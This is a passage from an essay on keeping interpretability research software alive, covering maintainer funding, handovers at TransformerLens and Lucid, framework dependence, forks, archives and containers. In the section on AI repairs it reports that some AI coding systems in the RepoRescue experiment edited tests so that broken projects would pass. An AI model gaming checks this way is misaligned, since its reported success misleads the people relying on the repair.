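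Coelho and Valente found that 82 of the 118 developers who replied to their survey had received no funding for their project. This is limited evidence on the effect of pay, because they did not survey developers of healthy projects, which may be just as badly funded.

Malviya Thakur and colleagues compared projects that lasted with ones that didn't. A project's risk of abandonment at any given time was 14% lower if its main developers included someone with a US government email address, and 8% higher if they included someone with a university address. They suggest that government laboratories may employ more professional software engineers, while students and postdocs at universities move on. These are associations, and government projects may differ in other ways.

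Whether maintainers are researchers or engineers may matter as much as their pay. Lucid's maintainers were researchers who stopped needing it when their subject changed. Meyer and Larson came to TransformerLens as engineers, so a new research question is less likely to make them lose interest in it. They still need time and an income, and Meyer stepped back after less than two years.

### Finding a successor

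Handing a project to a volunteer often fails. Coelho and Valente found two abandoned projects whose owners had given them to new maintainers, who made only minor changes. In five other cases, volunteers offered to help but the owners ignored or did not accept the offer. These projects had all failed, so the researchers also looked at 35 that had recovered after a nearly inactive year. Fourteen had gained new main developers, and two had been transferred to new maintainers.

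The handover at TransformerLens was gradual. Larson followed Meyer's work from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn, and could still ask Meyer about the design while finishing the release (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). But when volunteers tried to move Lucid's methods into Captum, ProGamerGov had to explain Ludwig Schubert's design to a reviewer without Schubert's help. A successor who is named only when the founder leaves may get permission to merge changes without learning why the code is written the way it is.

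A successful handover can still change a project a great deal. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens replaced the core design of Nanda's library. That change suits a tool whose users mainly want it to work with new models. Distill's editors refused to hand over their journal because they wanted to preserve a particular style, which a capable successor might have threatened more than an idle one.

### Depending on a framework

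A tool can last while depending on a single framework. Captum depends entirely on PyTorch and has outlived Lucid, which had trouble with TensorFlow. TransformerLens has even moved towards greater dependence on outside code. Earlier versions rewrote every language model in the library's own code so that the same analysis would run on all of them. Each new type of model took a lot of work to add, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug.

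TransformerLens 3.0 instead leaves each model as its developers published it on Hugging Face. A small adapter maps each model's parts to standard names, so users can still use the same names across models. The library now supports 48 model families, up from about two dozen at version 2.0. It relies more on Hugging Face's code than before, but its maintainers have much less code of their own to maintain.

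Avoiding frameworks wouldn't remove the need for upkeep. For *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 193 Python projects that had once worked but fail on a recent version of the language. The main cause was a change in another package in 113 of them, and a removal from Python's standard library in 67. Coelho and Valente attribute only 14 of the 104 project failures they studied to outdated technology, which suggests that most projects lose their maintainers for other reasons. It is therefore better to limit how much code touches a framework than to avoid frameworks altogether.

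### Static files and servers

Distill's articles are still available, though the journal has stopped publishing, because they are static files, which any server can host. Static files suit finished results, including most of what Microscope displayed.

Static files can't replace a service that runs new experiments. NDIF exists because many researchers lack the hardware to run large models themselves, and Neuronpedia also runs models on request, for example to show what happens when a visitor strengthens a feature. Neuronpedia publishes its server code and over four terabytes of data, so another group could start a copy if Lin stopped. That group would need money for servers, and old links would still lead to the original address.

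### Licences, copies and AI repairs

A permissive licence allows users to continue a project without asking its owner. Google, for example, copied an abandoned Android library and developed the copy, or fork, into a project with over 6,000 stars. Such successes are rare. The failed projects in Coelho and Valente's survey had a median of 400 forks, but for three quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had at most 13 stars.

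Demand for a working version isn't enough to replace an abandoned library. *RepoRescue* reports that users created 2,851 forks of 47 Python libraries after the maintainers had stopped work, and no single fork replaced the original. Lucid's TensorFlow 2 fork hasn't replaced the original either. A licence lets people copy the code, but the original owner keeps the name and address where users look for it.

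AI has made the repairs themselves much easier. In the *RepoRescue* experiment, five AI coding systems tried to fix the 193 broken projects, and the best one got the original tests passing again in 51.8% of them. Some systems had edited the tests to make them pass. Without those edits, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 49.7% of projects and the other four in 20% to 24%.

Of 34 unmaintained libraries that passed the tests after repair, only 22 worked in realistic situations. The experiment used weaker models than those now available, so current systems would probably do better. Converting Lucid to a current framework is now much less work than it was in 2021.

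Finding a repaired version of a tool is becoming harder than repairing it. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a new interpretability tool often costs "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but that the results are scattered and hard to discover. Neuronpedia therefore opened a public index of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. Such an index could direct readers from an old article to a working copy of Lucid, if someone keeps it up to date.

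### Permanent archives

Researchers often leave code and data on a personal website, which may disappear when they change jobs. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that up to about a third of the material accompanying software research papers from 2017 was inaccessible. Links to personal sites and temporary storage failed much more often than links to GitHub or Zenodo, an archive for research data. This is a reason to deposit a copy in an archive, which takes far less work than maintaining a library.

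Archiving software doesn't keep it working. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) tried to evaluate 39 test cases from saved versions of research code, and managed 13 at first and 24 after limited repairs.

One remedy is a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) automatically built containers for 443 notebooks that accompanied biomedical papers. The containers fixed two thirds of the earlier failures caused by missing or incompatible software, but 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced their original outputs poorly because of other errors or randomness in the calculations.

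Lucid normally starts each picture from random noise, so even a perfectly preserved copy of the software might not exactly reproduce the picture in an article. An archive for this kind of research should therefore contain the finished pictures and the exact network as well as the code, so that readers can check a published claim about a neuron even if nobody can run Lucid any more.

### When to let a tool lapse

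Maintaining a tool takes time that researchers could spend on new questions. If they have answered the question it was built for, or decided that it no longer matters, they may be right to stop. Seventeen of the developers in Coelho and Valente's survey considered their projects complete, including one who wrote that "it achieved all its goals, and it's done". Another had relied only on Git and basic Unix tools, which change so little that the project should keep working for years. A library built on TensorFlow can't be complete in this sense, but its owners may still decide that its remaining uses don't justify the work.

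Stopping maintenance is easiest to justify when few people depend on the code. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that other projects used 11% of the code written for particular publications, compared with 37% of scientific infrastructure. Lucid was somewhere between these two kinds of software, because it grew out of one article and then became a library for other researchers.

Researchers may return to questions that once seemed settled. Liv Gorton returned to InceptionV1 in 2024, but Lucent's copy of the network differed slightly from the original. An exact, runnable copy of the original would have prevented this discrepancy, without anyone having to add features to Lucid or answer users' questions.

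Owners who let a tool lapse should at least announce it. The failed projects in the survey had a median of 18 open issues and five unmerged pull requests, each of them volunteered work. Distill's editors published a clear notice. Without one, contributors can spend time on repairs that go unmerged, as Shulk97 did with Lucid.
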